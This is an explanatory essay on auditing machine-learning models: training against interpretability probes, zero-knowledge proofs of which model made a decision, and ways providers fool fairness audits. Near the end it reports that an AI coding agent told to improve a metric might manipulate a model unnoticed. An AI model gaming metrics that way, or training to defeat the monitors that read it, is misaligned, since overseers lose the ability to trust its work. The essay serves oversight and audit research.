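### Whether to train on the check at all

Many AI safety researchers have argued that developers should never train a model on an interpretability tool's output. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers need these tools to detect misbehavior, and that training on a tool's output teaches the model to defeat the tool.

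Byrnes agrees that the simple version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for systems that keep their beliefs separate from their desires, as he thinks the human brain does. In such a system, a tool could read the beliefs and influence a reward that updates only the desires, so the reward wouldn't directly distort what the tool reads. He considers this a research direction that might still fail. Current language models don't have this separation.

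The case for conditional use is that a developer doesn't have to use every check in training. Goodfire likens interpretability to a "test set", data kept out of training to measure how well a model has learned. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also argues against a blanket ban, because new probes still worked after training.

The results so far support a narrower rule, that a model should not be trained against the check that will decide whether it is acceptable. The frozen probes behaved as Mowshowitz would predict, and a developer relying on their scores would have approved models that still complied with harmful requests. The other experiments show that training on internal signals can improve behaviour, but the researchers needed separate behavioural tests to confirm the improvement.

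A held-out check must also be able to fail independently of the check used in training. A second probe fitted to the same labels may miss the same things as the first. In the college example, another method for detecting the use of sex would miss the use of woodwork, as the proof does, but comparing men's and women's admission rates would reveal the problem.

Repeated use wears out a held-out check as well. Suppose 5% of gamed models pass it by luck. If a developer trains 20 gamed models independently and keeps any that pass, the chance of ending up with at least one is

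$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Although the check was never part of the loss, it affected which model the developer chose. The developer therefore has to either limit how often it consults the check and record the failures, or leave the final test to someone else.

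## What an outside auditor can check

Suppose a bank uses an error-free verifier to prove that a woman's income and debts guarantee her refusal. The proof doesn't explain her refusal if the bank used a different model to make the decision. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) call this model swapping in *ExpProof*. A provider can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, switch models for particular inputs, or change the model after an audit. The bouncer problem, where a provider invents a new model for each applicant, is an extreme case.

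Publishing the model would make swapping easy to detect, but companies keep their models secret for commercial and legal reasons. Two cryptographic tools let a provider show which model it used without publishing it.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. The bank combines its model's weights with a random number, feeds them into a cryptographic function that returns a short string, and publishes the string. The commitment is binding, meaning the bank can't feasibly find other weights that give the same string. It is also hiding, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights.

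A commitment alone doesn't show that a particular decision came from the committed model. To show this, the bank also needs a zero-knowledge proof, which lets it convince someone that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about it.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend thinks a red ball and a green ball are identical. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, that person could only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

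The provider writes the model's calculation as a long list of arithmetic steps and proves that every step is correct for the committed weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company. The company first proves to an auditor that its committed model is accurate enough. Later, it sends each customer a proof that the same model decided their claim, so it can't swap in a different model after the audit.

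### How ExpProof works

ExpProof applies these tools to LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of a record. The system works as follows:

1. The bank publishes commitments to its weights and to a random number $r_p$. The model's architecture is public. LIME's settings are either public or part of the commitment.
2. A customer sends a record $x$ and another random number, $r_v$.
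3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision and the outputs for the altered copies, and that a fixed formula generated those copies from $r_p + r_v$. Since neither side controls the sum, the bank can't choose copies that make the explanation look better.

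Repeating LIME's fitting procedure inside the proof would be slow, so the bank instead proves that its linear model is close to the best possible fit. It supplies extra numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on the penalised error that any linear model could achieve. If the limit is 5.00 and the bank's model has a penalised error of 5.02, that error is within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

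Yadav and colleagues tested this on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered copies per explanation. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. They also tested BorderLIME, which finds a nearby record with the opposite decision and explains that record instead. This helps when an applicant is so far from the decision boundary that all the altered copies get the same decision.

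| Model | Method | Time to create proof | Time to check proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

To measure the quality of the explanations, the researchers took 1,000 points near each applicant and counted how often LIME's linear model and the real model agreed. The versions of LIME that took less computation to prove did about as well as the standard one. BorderLIME did at least as well and sometimes better. The neural networks lost about 1% of their accuracy because the researchers had to round the weights to four decimal places for the proof software.

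ExpProof guarantees that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but not that LIME's explanation is faithful. A bank could commit to a scaffolded model, which gives harmless answers to LIME's queries, and the proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent this, and suggest also requiring a zero-knowledge proof of how the provider trained the model.

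### Proving a sufficient reason without revealing the model

A sufficient reason would withstand scaffolding, but no published system appears to prove one in zero knowledge. The closest system Yadav and colleagues mention is FairProof, which certifies the fairness of confidential neural networks. They suggest using a method similar to FairProof's to prove that a decision stays the same within some distance of an input, which amounts to proving an empty sufficient reason.

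A bank could probably use a verifier that outputs a checkable proof. It would run the verifier privately, then prove in zero knowledge that the checking program accepts that proof for the committed weights. The customer would learn that the reason is sufficient without seeing the model. Zero-knowledge proof software works with whole numbers, which would avoid floating-point errors.

Showing that the reason is minimal would take fairly little computation, because the bank can confirm each counterexample with a single run of the model. Showing that it is sufficient would take much more, because the verifier's proof may split into a huge number of cases, and the zero-knowledge proof would have to cover them all.

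Monotonic models look like the best place to start. For such a model, two runs show that a reason is sufficient. With one counterexample per feature, a five-feature reason would need seven runs, compared with about 300 in ExpProof. The bank would also have to prove once that its model is monotonic, and it could still choose a convenient reason or use a proxy.

### When the provider knows the test data

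Cryptography can also certify a model's accuracy or fairness, but the result may apply only to the audit data. Luck and colleagues studied a provider that knows the audit dataset in advance. The provider can design training data that produce a model that performs well on the audit dataset and badly on other data, without breaking the cryptography or changing the training procedure. One such model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but was right on less than 30% of new examples from the same distribution.

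The same approach defeated audits of fairness and of differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. It also weakens the case for a proof of training, since the provider did train the model on the data it committed to. Of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed, three were vulnerable, and three more would be if their audits used public data, as their descriptions suggest.

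The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model and training data before the auditor draws the test data. The auditor also needs new test data for each audit, because a provider may learn the test set during the first one. A sufficient reason doesn't depend on test data, so this attack can't make one false. But an auditor who wants to compare approval rates needs data about real people.

### How much unfairness can survive an audit

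In many audits, the company does not commit to a particular model. Research on manipulation-proof auditing, which Yan and Zhang introduced in 2022, assumes the company may switch models after the audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers on the records the auditor checked.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness such a company can add. To widen the gap between two groups' approval rates, it would approve people it had refused in the favoured group and refuse people it had approved in the other. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions it could reverse in this way, $B$ the number of records the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the records, the company can increase the gap by at least

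$$\max\left\{\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}},\ 0\right\}$$

Suppose a bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 275 of the men and 250 of the women, a gap of 5 percentage points. It could reverse the decisions about 225 refused men and 250 approved women, so $N = 475$. If the auditor checks 100 people, the bank can still widen the gap by

$$\frac{475 - 100}{500} = 75 \text{ points}$$

and end up with a gap of 80. To limit the increase to 5 points, the auditor would have to check 450 of the 1,000 applicants.

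This calculation assumes that the auditor checks only people whose decisions the bank would want to reverse. An auditor who also needs a representative sample can't do that. Suppose the sample has 50 men and 50 women, and its gap must be within 5 points of the real gap. Then at most 55 of the 100 checks can go to people whose decisions the bank would want to reverse, and the bank can widen the gap by 84 points.

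Real models were much less flexible in the researchers' experiments. On the Florida criminal records, a logistic regression could barely increase the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 people, because a model with few parameters can't change some answers without changing others. The formula assumes that the company can change any decision individually, which it could do by attaching a list of exceptions to an ordinary model. A commitment with a proof for every decision would prevent the switch, because the company would have to keep using the audited model.

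### Answers prepared for the auditor

A provider can also leave its model unchanged and give the auditor false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches, and deleted the ads they returned.

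A few false answers may be enough to pass an audit. If the audit covers 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves the gap between the two groups by half a percentage point, so two changed answers can hide a gap that is one point over the limit.

#### Checking answers against private knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who has a dataset with the correct answers. The auditor sends all the queries at once, then checks whether the model's answers are fair and plausible. Answers are plausible if they differ from the correct ones on no more than a set share of records. The method assumes that the provider's real model would pass the plausibility test and that some fair model would too.

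The dataset must be private, because a provider that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that pass both tests. Without that knowledge, the provider's best strategy is to make its answers fair by changing as few of them as possible.

The plausibility test has to allow some errors, because even a model whose answers are reported honestly makes them. Suppose the auditor allows 15% of answers to be wrong and the provider's real model is wrong on 12%. The provider can then falsify at least another 3% of its answers. If the two groups are the same size, this can hide a gap of 6 percentage points between them. If the auditor's labels show no gap between the groups, the test can't detect the falsified answers, because changing the answers to look fair brings them closer to the labels.

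In experiments with employment records and photos of celebrities, providers could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 records stopped the deception when the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling. Good models make few errors on that task, so the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other three cases shown, providers could still hide some unfairness.

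#### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the provider which answers the auditor will look at. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate records, and the provider commits to an answer for every one. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset using private information retrieval, a technique for looking up a database entry without revealing which one.

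To retrieve the second of three answers, for example, the auditor encrypts the list (0, 1, 0) and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies each number by the corresponding answer and adds the results without decrypting anything. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is the second answer. With the smallest database the researchers tested, each lookup took about a millisecond.

The auditor also needs some records for which it already knows the provider's real decision, perhaps from ordinary customers. If the provider falsifies a share $m/n$ of its answers and fails to recognise a known record with probability $q$, then $k$ known records expose it with probability

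$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

The table shows a provider that wants to hide half of its approval gap from an auditor with 50 known records.

| Data and protected feature | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida records, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
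| Florida records, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These figures probably overstate the improvement in detection. They apply to a provider that removes the entire gap from the candidate set to maximize its chance of passing. A provider willing to take a risk could remove only half the gap. It would then falsify about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, with the same chance of detection, but would fail the fairness test about half the time. Hiding the questions makes cheating riskier in either case.

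The provider still knows the candidate set, so it can treat everyone in that set fairly and everyone else unfairly. Godinot and colleagues say encrypted queries to the model itself would prevent this, but are still too slow and restrictive for most uses.

### Samples that the provider selects

Some auditors never query the model and rely on a sample of past decisions supplied by the provider. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how fair a provider could make such a sample look without a regulator detecting the manipulation. In their setup, the regulator has the full dataset and uses seven statistical tests to check whether the sample is representative.

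The fairness measure is the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's, where 1 means equal rates and 0.8 is a common legal threshold. The table shows the highest ratio that passed all seven tests, for samples containing 10% or 20% of the data.

| Dataset | Real ratio | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
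| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

The provider could reach the threshold in three of the seven datasets. The fraud data were especially easy to manipulate because only about 1% of cases were positive, so a few records had a large effect on the ratio. The most successful methods used only real records, and either included convenient ones more often or replaced some with others from the dataset. The tests usually caught methods that invented new records.

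These results assume that the provider knows the tests and can keep drawing samples until one passes. Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and several different tests, but their main advice is that the provider should not choose the sample.

### What each level of access reveals

Even an auditor with the complete model may not know how the provider arrived at it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways a provider can get a model that suits it and is about as accurate as the best available. In hard manipulation, the provider edits a trained model's parameters. In soft manipulation, it trains many models by ordinary methods and keeps the one it likes best.

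A hard edit can target a single applicant. Many models add up values from a large number of decision trees, and the provider can raise some of these values and lower others so that the changes cancel out for everyone except that applicant. On four standard datasets, making a separate edit for each person tested could reverse the decision for all but one of them, while keeping the model's error within 1% of the original.

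Soft manipulation can affect fewer people. The researchers trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and looked for people for whom at least one near-equal model reversed the decision. With the same 1% tolerance, they found such a model for 4.6% of people in the census data, 12.8% in home-equity credit, 38.4% in the Florida records and 48.5% in German credit. Requiring the models to do well on several measures of accuracy and fairness reduced these figures to 3.4%, 9.3%, 22.9% and 35.0%.

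| What the auditor receives | Hard manipulation | Soft manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus queries to the model | Undetected | Undetected |
| The above, plus training data and code | Detected | Undetected |
| The above, plus a pre-registered search plan | Detected | Detected |

The comparison assumes that providers may describe their work vaguely but won't risk the penalties for an outright lie. It has no separate level for access to the weights, which would let an auditor run a verifier and test any record without relying on the provider's answers. That would expose scaffolding and false answers, provided the weights belong to the model in use. But an edited weight looks like any other, so the auditor would still need the data and code to discover that training didn't produce it.

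To detect soft manipulation, an auditor needs a plan that the provider registered before training, stating which models and settings it would try and how it would choose between them. The auditor can then check whether the final model is the one the plan would have selected. Data and code aren't enough, because rerunning the code reproduces the disclosed model without showing which models the provider rejected. A commitment made after the search doesn't help either.

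Chou and colleagues tested decisions, but a provider could use the same kind of search to find an accurate model whose sufficient reasons rarely include sex. This could also happen unintentionally. Chou and colleagues warn that an AI coding agent told to improve a metric might manipulate a model in either way without the developer noticing.

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in areas such as credit, hiring and forensic evidence. All the areas required some documentation, and most allowed a regulator or court to request data or code, but none required pre-registration. Chou and colleagues think pre-registration would be easy for a single analysis, such as DNA evidence in a trial. It is harder for a loan model that the bank keeps updating, because the bank can't predict every future change. For models like this, they recommend keeping dated versions, so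 that a court can judge a disputed decision by the version that produced it.
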